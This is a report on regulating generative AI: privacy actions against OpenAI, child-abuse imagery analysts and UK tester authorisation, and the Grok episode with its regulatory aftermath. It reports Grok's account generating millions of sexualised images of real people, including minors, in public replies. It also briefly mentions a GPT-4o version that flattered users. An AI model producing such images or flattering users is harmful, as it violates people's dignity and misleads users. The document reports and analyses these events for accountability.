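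The Italian court suspended OpenAI's €15 million fine on 21 March 2025 and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). It did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the EU's "one-stop-shop" privacy rule, the regulator in the country of a company's main European base takes the lead. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time of the breach, but set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024. According to Rijo's *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds*, the court ruled that the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, lost jurisdiction once OpenAI had the Irish subsidiary.

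The rule sensibly spares companies a separate decision from each national regulator on the same conduct. In this case it allowed OpenAI to change its regulator between the events and the penalty. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), called the result a procedural defeat that in practice amounts to a defeat on the merits. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had a legal basis to train on people's data, which matters far more to users than the €15 million penalty.

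The emergency ban was the stronger measure. It came within days and cut OpenAI off from a whole country's users, while the fine took another nineteen months and was later overturned. But a ban is crude, because it also takes the service away from people who were content with it.

The complaint about age checks also shows how meeting one privacy demand can create another problem. To protect children, OpenAI now analyses how everyone uses the product, estimating from signals such as behaviour whether each user is under 18 and checking again as new signals arrive. An adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager can prove their age through an outside company, Persona.

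### Canadian regulators and a timetable

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and the privacy regulators of Québec, British Columbia and Alberta published a joint report on ChatGPT, *PIPEDA Findings #2026-002*, on 6 May 2026. They found that OpenAI had collected vast amounts of personal information, including details about health, political views and children, without valid consent, and that many users did not know that OpenAI used their data to train ChatGPT. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*, the regulators also found that the company had released ChatGPT without fully addressing known privacy risks.

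OpenAI agreed that within three months of the report it would notify people using ChatGPT on the web without signing in that their chats may be reviewed and used for training, and advise them not to share sensitive information. Within six months, it would make the data it sends to people who request their records easier to understand. It also promised to filter names and phone numbers out of public datasets and to adopt a formal policy on how long it keeps personal information.

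The federal commissioner considers the case conditionally resolved, but British Columbia and Alberta do not, and Québec still disputes the question of consent. The investigation began in 2023, so the regulators, like the Garante, were examining a product already in wide use. The notice appears before users type anything private, but it leaves them to protect themselves, and someone in distress may not read it.

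In May, British Columbia's privacy regulator faulted OpenAI for collecting too much data without consent, and in September the province's government sued the company for failing to warn the police. A company can get consent for training and still report an emergency, but the two positions conflict over how long to keep conversations. OpenAI's reviewers look for patterns over time, and the police may need a chat long after someone wrote it. Van Rootselaar attacked the school eight months after OpenAI banned her account, so if the company had deleted the chats after six months, it would have had nothing from that account to give the investigators.

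## Child-protection analysts and AI-generated abuse imagery

If an image generator produces a picture of child sexual abuse, the developer's staff cannot examine it as freely as OpenAI's staff may read a flagged conversation. In the UK it is a crime to create, possess or distribute such imagery, whether it came from a camera or an AI system. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the UK government told Parliament that the law either blocks companies from testing whether a model can produce such imagery or exposes them to significant legal risk if they do.

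Red teaming a model's filters against child abuse imagery means trying to get an illegal image out of the model, and a successful attempt may itself be an offence. This keeps developers from doing important tests, so they struggle to tell when a safeguard fails or whether a repair has worked.

Outside reports of abuse imagery are also harder for developers to use than reports of, say, a fake flood picture. Nobody should forward an abuse image, and a developer that kept one to study would risk prosecution. Developers therefore have to rely on the few people permitted to view these images, who must describe what they find without sharing the images themselves.

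### The people with permission to look

In Britain, many of these analysts work at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds abuse imagery online and gets it removed. The IWF has legal permission to view, assess and keep this material, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026). Its American counterpart, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), runs the CyberTipline, where US companies must report suspected abuse imagery once they become aware of it.

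In 2025 the CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports, and those from companies contained 61.8 million files, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Analysts label files by type of content, the children's estimated age range and details such as violence, and these labels help the police decide what to open first. NCMEC refers a report to the police if the company has supplied enough information, usually about the user, the imagery and a possible location, and otherwise classes it as "informational". Staff escalated more than 53,000 reports that were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. They also sent companies more than 172,000 notices asking them to review or remove material, which came down after 2.6 days on average.

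With AI imagery, analysts also have to work out whether the scene ever happened. Kerry Smith, IWF's chief executive, writes that its experts can often recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the victim and that the event never took place. An analyst who does not know the child cannot tell this from the file. Some convincing AI images therefore probably pass as photographs, and IWF's counts of AI imagery may be too low. Mistaking an AI image for a photograph could also send the police looking for a child who does not exist.

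Report Remove, which IWF runs with the counselling service Childline, lets under-18s in the UK ask for sexual images of themselves to be blocked. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives a figure of 420 reports so far in 2026 from children who believed the images were faked or manipulated, compared with 397 in all of 2025. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) includes pictures altered without AI, so the figure does not measure AI alone. But the children reporting these images know that the picture is false, while an analyst may not.

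### Fingerprints of known images

Once analysts have confirmed that a file shows child abuse, software can recognise copies of it by *hash matching*. The software computes the hash, or fingerprint, of an uploaded file and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images. A platform can block a matching upload without any employee having to view it, as Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* explains.

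NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies. A wrong entry could lead many platforms to block an innocent picture and report the person who posted it. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies that had chosen to use them. IWF offers small businesses a matching tool called *Image Intercept*.

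The method works well because offenders share the same files repeatedly. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, of which 13.9 million were unique. Images of one child have circulated for 20 years and appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions.

A newly generated image is not on any hash list, because no analyst has seen it. If analysts find it and add its hash, software can block further copies, but the next image from the same generator will have a different hash. A developer can therefore use hash matching to check training data and user uploads, but not to judge whether its model's new pictures are illegal.

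On 16 November 2026, Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, announced measures that will require more services to use hash matching, which detects known abuse imagery. Some services will also have to use automated tools that look for previously unknown abuse imagery. Ofcom expects the measures to take effect in early 2027 if Parliament approves them. The tools that look for unknown imagery estimate what a picture shows, so they will sometimes be wrong. Companies will need people to settle cases such as a parent's bath-time photograph, and the new rules may well give analysts more files to review.

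### What the counts measure

Published figures for AI-related abuse imagery range from a few hundred to 1.5 million, mainly because the organisations count different things:

| Who counted, and when | Number | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| IWF, 2025 | 491 | Reports containing realistic AI imagery |
| IWF, 2025 | 8,029 | Individual AI images and videos |
| IWF, January to June 2026 | 6,310 | Individual AI images, without videos |
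| NCMEC, 2025 | 1.5 million | Reports with any link to generative AI |
| NCMEC, 2025, without Amazon's bulk reports | about 400,000 | Reports with any link to generative AI |
| NCMEC, 2025 | over 182,000 | Reports of offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate AI abuse imagery |
| NCMEC, 2025 | over 7,000 | Reports of users generating or possessing it |

The IWF confirmed 491 reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery in 2025 (The Independent, *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*, 2026), up from 193 in 2024. These were about one in 635 of the 312,030 reports it confirmed in 2025 (The Star, *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025*, 2026). Each report refers to one webpage, which may contain a single image or hundreds.

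Counts of webpages and counts of images can move in opposite directions. According to the notes to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), IWF's AI reports more than doubled between the first ten months of 2024 and the same period in 2025, from 199 to 426, but the number of AI images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560. Over the whole of 2025, that number rose by 14%, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Videos alone rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. In six months of 2026, IWF's analysts assessed more still images than the roughly 4,500 they had assessed in all of 2025.

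All these figures count what analysts found, so they also depend on how hard people looked. Debi Fry of Childlight, a child-safety research institute in Edinburgh, cautioned that better detection and reporting might explain some of the increase, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026).

NCMEC recorded 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is easy to misread because 1.1 million of those reports came from Amazon's AI business, which had found suspected abuse imagery in data meant for training models. According to the technology news site Techdirt, nearly 80% of the "Generative AI" reports in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated abuse imagery. Most were about known images that Amazon had found while checking its data. The New York Times corrected a story about 485,000 of these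 reports, but the correction described them as AI-generated material and attempts to make it, which was still wrong for most of them.

The figure of 182,000 counts reports, not images. Only about 7,000 reports were about users who had generated or possessed AI abuse imagery, so most of the 182,000 seem to concern attempts. A report of an attempt shows that a company noticed what a user was trying to do, and it may be evidence that a safeguard worked.

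### A million reports without details

Amazon and its subsidiaries sent NCMEC 64,195 reports in 2024. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, called the following year's surge "really an outlier" in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). She said Amazon's reports contained almost no information about where the data came from. NCMEC found nothing in the 1.1 million reports that could help identify an offender or a victim.

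Amazon had a partial excuse, because a company that finds an illegal image in data collected from the web has no customer to name. But it may know the image's web address, which would let NCMEC ask the site's host to remove it.

The reporting form added to the confusion. Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre, pointed out that companies had a single "Generative AI" checkbox for very different events. Without further details, NCMEC could not distinguish an old photograph in a training set from a newly generated image or a typed request. Stanford CIS argued that the form had to change, because a more detailed one might have prevented months of public misunderstanding.

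More than 10% of the technology industry's reports in 2025 contained too little information to show where the offence had happened. NCMEC named twelve companies that had this problem in more than half of their reports, including four AI businesses: Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and X.AI. NCMEC notifies companies whose reports consistently lack substance, and in early 2026 it saw significant improvements from Amazon AI Services, X.AI and the dating app Grindr, with their reports leading to more police referrals and more notices to hosting companies. NCMEC does not explain why these companies improved, but a public list and unflattering press coverage probably helped.

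This is one of the few cases in which reviewers judged the quality of companies' reports, told the companies, and then saw a change. The feedback improved the reports but did not show whether the companies' models had become safer.

### The UK's plan to authorise testers

On 12 November 2025 the UK government announced a scheme under which ministers could authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations such as the IWF to test legally whether a model can produce abuse imagery. According to the memorandum to Parliament, ministers could also authorise people inside government departments. The scheme would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images of adults.

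The government also promised to bring together experts in AI and child safety to help design safeguards that would protect sensitive data, prevent illegal images from leaking and support the researchers' wellbeing.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm DWF (2026), and Section 255 brought the testing provisions into force on 29 June. These provisions let the Secretary of State make regulations that create a legal defence for testers, but both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations first, and the Act sets no deadline for making them. Until the regulations apply and a minister has authorised a particular tester, that tester faces the same legal risk as before.

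Under the Act, the regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, let ministers suspend or withdraw it, and make breaching the conditions a criminal offence punishable by a fine. They may also charge testers fees to cover the scheme's costs. Ministers will not need Parliament's approval for each authorisation. The government argued that testers may change and that a slow process could leave gaps in testing. That is reasonable for such a fast-changing technology, but the section does not require ministers to publish the testers' names or results, so the public may not learn which models have been tested.

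An authorised tester could provide the check that developers now lack. After the developer repaired a safeguard, the tester could try again and report how often the model still failed, without sending anyone an image. Even if 3,000 attempts produced no illegal image, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Offenders may also try methods that the tester did not think of.

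A developer that tests its own model has a reason to accept a good result, as OpenAI did when it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. IWF knows the material far better than any developer and has offered to audit models before and after release. But it has AI developers among its paying members, so it could end up testing companies that help fund it. California's new rules for AI auditors are meant to prevent such conflicts of interest. The British regulations could at least require testers to disclose these payments.

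These provisions do not require developers to have their models tested, and the developers whose models most need testing are the least likely to volunteer. *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* (Digital Watch, 2025) reports that campaigners called for mandatory safeguards when the government announced the plan. Testing before release is especially important for models that people can download, because the developer cannot recall every copy once a fault appears.

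In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked about making recommendations on preventing abuse imagery mandatory for all AI developers. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered by pointing to existing criminal law, the Online Safety Act and the planned testing defence (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He has since said that "nothing is off the table" on further regulation, while the IWF has continued to call for binding law.

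### Voluntary commitments and Amazon's record

Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds tools to detect child abuse imagery, and All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit that works on responsible technology, organised voluntary Safety by Design commitments for companies that develop generative AI. Amazon says its commitment is meant to reduce the risk that people will misuse its AI services for child exploitation.

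According to Amazon's transparency report for 2025, the company sits on NCMEC's board and gives the organisation millions of dollars in cloud-computing credits. This support helped NCMEC improve the systems that sort and process CyberTipline reports. Amazon also gives Thorn credits to run its tools. In the same year, Amazon also sent NCMEC 1.1 million reports that nobody could act on.

Amazon's record is better than that contrast suggests, because it searched its training data, found suspected abuse imagery and reported it. A company that never looked would have reported nothing and attracted no criticism. If regulators or journalists treat a high number of reports as a sign of guilt, they will give companies a reason to search less thoroughly.

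Money and board seats, however, don't show how Amazon's models behave. A signatory to the voluntary commitments can promise to make its models safe, but like everyone else, it faces legal risk in Britain if it tests them directly to prove this. The UK scheme would remove that obstacle for authorised testers but would not require anyone to use it. A signatory that does business in Britain could back up its promise by applying for authorisation and publishing its failure rates.

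### The strain on reviewers

NCMEC labelled more than 14.6 million files in 2025. Hash matching is one of its main protections for staff because it detects copies, so analysts don't have to see the same abuse again.

Generated imagery weakens this protection because analysts must judge each new picture. NCMEC has classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated abuse material since 2023. Adding all of them to its shared list would take at least 474,000 reviews, three for each file. The content can also be worse. IWF placed 65% of the AI videos it found in 2025 in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. When viewing AI imagery, its analysts may recognise a child whose real abuse they have already seen.

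The UK government has so far promised only in general terms to support researchers' wellbeing. The Act lets ministers set conditions for testers but does not mention their welfare. Ministers could require testers to limit the time staff spend viewing images, offer counselling and let people move to other work without losing pay. Such conditions would matter most at AI companies, where testers and their colleagues may never have worked with this material.

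The usual ways of making review more reliable conflict with the reviewers' welfare when the material is abuse imagery. A second opinion, which helps when doctors judge a chatbot's answers, requires another person to look at the image. An authorised tester could have software sort a model's outputs and ask analysts to check only a sample. A smaller sample would expose analysts to less of the imagery but leave the developer less certain that the software had sorted the outputs correctly.

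## Regulators, victims and Grok's sexualised images of real people

Child-protection analysts usually have to tell a developer about images that somebody else has published. Elon Musk's company xAI, however, both made the chatbot Grok and owned the social network X, where Grok had a public account. Users could ask that account to alter a photograph in someone else's post, and the altered picture appeared as a public reply. One corporate group was therefore both developer and deployer, and had the requests, pictures and complaints on its own servers. Even so, the account posted millions of sexualised images of real people around the turn of 2026, and xAI took until mid-January to stop most of this on X.

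### How the images spread

xAI had offered an adult setting on Grok's own website since August 2025. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European research group, describes how X users increasingly asked Grok's account to undress people, and how this escalated through December. The Independent dates the feature for altering real photographs to 29 December. Two days later Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini, and interest exploded. In the nine days from 31 December the account posted more than 4.4 million images, against 311,762 in the nine days before, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an investigation for The New York Times.

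Some of the women in the pictures were musicians, actresses or influencers, and others seemed to be ordinary users. One of the women posted on 5 January that she had not given permission for a sexualised image of herself and wanted it deleted at once. Unlike the resident who saw the false flood photograph, she did not have to work out which company had made the picture. But she was asking for the removal of one image while the Grok account was producing thousands more every hour.

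On 28 December, Grok's account posted an "apology" for sexualised images of two young girls. On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted another post: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." Such posts are weak evidence that anyone at xAI had read a complaint or decided anything, because the account mostly publishes text that the model generates. News outlets nevertheless treated them as the company's answer. The first restriction came five or six days after the second post.

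### How researchers estimated the scale

Four groups counted the images while the episode was under way or soon after it.

| Who counted | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher | The account's images over 24 hours in early January | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour |
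| The New York Times | 525,000 images, 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were probably sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A random 20,000 images, 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |

Oh's count, published on 7 January in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), amounts to about 160,000 images a day. The Times estimate works out at 200,000, which is reasonably close given the different definitions used. The Times reporters used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to identify the sexual ones, then checked a selection by hand. The Center, a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023 over its research on hate speech, counted men and children as well as women, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. This broader definition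 explains some of the gap between 41% and 65%.

The Center's researchers found 101 sexualised images of children in their sample and scaled this up to more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes about age. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) states that "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse had been generated. This treats the middle of the range as its minimum and assumes that every image in the Center's broad category would meet a legal definition of abuse imagery.

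None of these totals is a count of victims. The Center did not assess whether people had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, and some users surely altered their own photographs. But AI Forensics found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok's account were replies to other users. The exact total is uncertain, but even a large error would leave hundreds of thousands of images, far more than any review team could examine one by one.

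### What each restriction changed

xAI's restrictions came in stages, and outside researchers tested the results within days.

| When | What the company restricted | What outsiders found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 January (accounts differ) | Only paying users could make images through Grok's account on X | Paying users had made 22% of the images before and now made virtually all of them |
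| 14 to 15 January | The account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing | The share of images with minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10%, but some revealing outfits still got through |
| From January | Similar limits on Grok's own app and website | On 19 and 20 January researchers still found sexualised images there |

The first step reduced the number of images, but it also made creating them a paid feature. The fall in the sexual share to below 10% is better news, and it probably reflects a change to the system. Charging for a feature should reduce the total without changing the share that is sexual, unless paying users want different pictures. AI Forensics measured the fall on 13 and 14 January, so xAI may have begun changing the system before X announced anything.

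Conger and colleagues found that, under X's new rule, the Grok account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reported that part of the change applied only where such images are illegal. A woman's protection could therefore depend on the country of the person altering her photograph.

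The larger gap was in the standalone app and website. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations from them and found that most of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Where people in the pictures seemed to be minors, it passed the pictures to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organisation with special reporting status under EU law. The Internet Watch Foundation separately found that people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception.

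In later tests, Reuters reported that Grok would still sexualise pictures of people even when told that the people shown had not consented, according to The News' *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described material still available long after the January promises. It also reported that Google's Gemini refused one test request and complied with another, so xAI is not the only company with this weakness. None of these tests gives a failure rate that outsiders could track from month to month, as a company's own testers could.

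### xAI's defence, and why it acted late

xAI's position was that the blame lay with users. According to TechSpot, an X spokesperson said that the company removes illegal content, permanently suspends accounts and works with the police where necessary, and that anyone who makes illegal content with Grok will face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. Musk had written much the same on 3 January. He also accused the British government of looking for "any excuse for censorship", as quoted in City AM's *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X*. An American State Department official, Sarah Rogers, compared a possible British ban on X to Russian practice. Once X had introduced the second restriction, it declared "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity.

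The people who asked for these images did something wrong, and in many countries something criminal. But unlike a photo-editing program, Grok's account published the images in strangers' replies. AI Forensics adds that ordinary requests worked without any tricks, so xAI could have foreseen the result. Suspending accounts deals with one person at a time, after the picture exists, while a generator that refuses these requests stops anyone from making it.

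One likely reason the company waited, despite having so much information and control, is that the images were popular. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, though he did not mention the pictures. Musk was promoting the feature himself. Vergnolle argues that xAI had removed safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. This is her inference, and X and xAI did not answer The New York Times's questions.

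Another reason is that few people at xAI worked on Grok's safety. Vergnolle cites internal documents, reported by The Washington Post, which suggested that the safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires a platform of X's size to assess the risks of its services every year. X filed three such reports, and none of them assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child abuse imagery as a "low risk item". According to AI Forensics, X had acknowledged in general terms that generative AI was a source of risk.

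The Grok case went through the notice and report steps of the six-step feedback loop within days, then stalled at the decision step. If the Times estimate is right, each day of delay meant about 200,000 more sexualised images of women.

### Regulators in Britain, Ireland and the EU

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, demanded an explanation by the 9th and opened a formal investigation on the 12th. Its questions include whether X assessed the risks before making a significant change to its service, took illegal images down quickly and protected people from breaches of privacy law (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. When X announced the second restriction, Ofcom (2026) welcomed it but kept the investigation open to find out what had gone wrong.

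Technology secretary Liz Kendall said in January that victims would not accept any delay, but by October Ofcom had still reached no provisional finding. It reported that it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had broken the law, after which X could respond. A final decision is therefore unlikely before 2027.

During its investigation, Ofcom found that accounts without age checks could sometimes reach pornography on X, and X fixed this. Ofcom also persuaded SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, to block British users from making or viewing pornography with the standalone Grok service. A gap in the Online Safety Act meant Ofcom could not investigate illegal images made there. According to Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026), AI images that users share on a social network count as user content, while some chatbots that talk to one person at a time fall outside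 the rules. Ofcom says that, at its urging, the company limited images of real people on the standalone service in January. AI Forensics' findings from 20 January suggest that the limits came later or did not work well at first.

In Ireland, where many technology companies have their European base, the Data Protection Commission announced a formal inquiry into X on 17 February over sexualised images of real people, including children, that users had made with Grok. Two later Irish actions against X concern other matters. In September, the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, announced an inquiry into age checks in *Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code* (2026). In November, the Data Protection Commission asked X to stop training AI on personal data that an agent called Grok Bot had gathered, and X quickly complied, according to UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training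 on Grok Bot data*.

The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Its investigation under the Digital Services Act was still open on 3 December. To protect the documents until the investigation ends, the Commission will have to extend the order again before the new year. Vergnolle thinks the outcome will show whether the EU can enforce its rules at all, since child abuse imagery is the most clearly illegal type of content.

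Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January. French authorities widened an existing investigation of X to include deepfakes, and California's Attorney General opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January. Of all the early demands, India's came closest to an order to repair the system. Its technology ministry told X to remove unlawful content and punish users. It also ordered the company to review Grok's technology and governance, fix any shortcomings and report back, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

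These measures overlapped, so nobody can say which of them led xAI to act, but the dates are consistent with pressure having mattered. X limited the feature to paying users on the day of Ofcom's deadline or the day before, and announced the stricter limit within three days of the formal investigation and the two national blocks.

### What 61 privacy authorities asked for

A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, so altering it without consent is also a matter for privacy regulators. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office opened its own investigation, according to the law firm CMS's article *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. On 23 February 2026, 61 data protection authorities published the *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (EDPS, 2026). The signatories came from every inhabited continent and included the Irish, Italian, British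 and Canadian regulators, but no US authority signed.

They asked organisations that develop or use image generators to do four things:

- build strong safeguards against the misuse of personal information and against intimate images made without consent
- explain clearly what their systems can do, which safeguards they have and what happens to people who misuse them
- give people an effective, accessible way to have harmful content removed, and respond rapidly
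- protect children with stronger safeguards and with information they can understand

This list covers both the image and the system that made it, and it is addressed to both developers and deployers, so neither can leave the work to the other. The authorities planned to share information about their approaches, but they named no company, set no deadline and announced no joint investigation. Their statement came almost six weeks after X's second restriction. Italy's Garante took only days to restrict ChatGPT in 2023, though it acted alone and a court later annulled its fine.

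### Removing a picture and repairing the generator

In the United States, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including images made with AI. Platforms that mainly host users' content had until 19 May 2026 to give victims a way to request removal. They must take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, can treat failures to comply as unfair or deceptive business practices.

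The removal duty came too late for the women whose pictures Grok altered in January. It would also have missed many of them, because the legal definition covers nudity and sexual acts but usually not images in which the chatbot put a woman in swimwear. AI Forensics makes a similar criticism of laws in general, noting that people can use such tools to humiliate someone without nudity, for example by removing a Muslim woman's hijab.

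A 48-hour deadline is much better for victims than waiting for a platform to answer when it likes. But the deadline only starts when a victim makes a request, so she has to find the picture first. Once the platform deletes it, the same user can ask the generator for another, and hash matching will not recognise a new image. Even if Grok's account had removed every reported picture within two days in January, it could still have posted some 400,000 new sexualised images of women in those two days. Removing images does not change the model. For that, someone at the company has to treat the requests as evidence about the model, and platforms can meet the 48-hour deadline without doing this.

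Meeting a deadline can also hide poor decisions. In May 2026, X promised Ofcom that it would review reports of terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average. It met the target in its first quarterly report, but Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively X was taking down illegal content.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned the sale and use of AI systems that produce sexually explicit or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban has three parts, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*. Companies may not market a system for this purpose, or market one without reasonable safety measures against it, and deployers may not use a system to make such images. The second part matters most for a general chatbot like Grok, because xAI could say it built Grok for something else. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI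 ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and links to a tool anyone can use to complain about systems that the EU's AI Office supervises. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that removing content after the harm is done "is not nearly enough".

Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed a new ban when it had not yet enforced the Digital Services Act against X. Her objection is fair for Grok's account on X, which that law already covered. It is weaker for the standalone app. AI Forensics pointed out that the law did not cover the app, and researchers found the most explicit material there. The term "reasonable safety measures" must be defined before anyone can enforce it, and the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

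### Could public commentary have given a warning?

Regulators learned about Grok from news reports and from researchers who had collected the account's posts. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Google and the University of Edinburgh, describes a system that automatically looks for such problems in public discussion. The researchers took 5.7 million Reddit posts from 1,000 communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026. A language model picked out about 575,000 posts that described harm from AI or serious distress about it, and summarised each one. It then extracted short concepts from the summaries, merged duplicates and, without an expert list of risks, arranged the most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. Finally, it sorted the posts into these categories so the researchers could see which complaints were growing.

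Two researchers checked the model's decisions on 50 posts it had kept and 50 it had rejected. Of the kept posts, 35 were about harm. The paper estimates that the model found 97% of relevant posts, but this figure comes from the evenly split sample, and the model rejected about nine in ten posts overall. One of the 50 rejected posts seems to have been relevant. At that rate, the model would have found about 80% of the relevant posts in the full set and missed roughly 100,000. One error is too few for a firm estimate, but the true figure is probably below 97%.

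The system picked up sexual deepfakes, which dominated the largest subcategory under misleading content. Some people wrote that they had become targets after a widely used AI tool gained a feature for undressing people in photographs and posting the results. Rowe and colleagues do not name the tool or test how early the system would have given a warning. Their best evidence on speed is that posts from people grieving for a chatbot's old personality rose within days of a company replacing the model.

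A few days would have made little difference in Grok's case. The chatbot's account had posted its apology by 28 December, and by 31 December the detection company Copyleaks was finding about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it was monitoring. The researchers' method would also have missed much of what victims wrote. It covers Reddit, whose users are disproportionately young men, and skips comments and posts under 50 words. It would have missed the woman who demanded the deletion of her picture on 5 January, because she wrote fewer than 20 words and posted them on X.

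A tracker might have been more useful in the autumn of 2025, after xAI introduced its adult setting and before X's users got the feature for editing photographs. People already worried about where this was heading may have said so on Reddit. Rowe and colleagues leave the question of whether such worries reliably predict harm for future work. xAI did not need Reddit, since it could have counted the requests its own chatbot received in December.

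Outsiders have more to gain from such a tool because they cannot see those requests. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* describes how X blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch into sexualised images on the platform. Ofcom or a privacy authority could run the Reddit system every week at little cost, without a company's permission. If complaints about one product suddenly rose, the regulator would have grounds to demand the company's own figures, as Ofcom did with X on 5 January.
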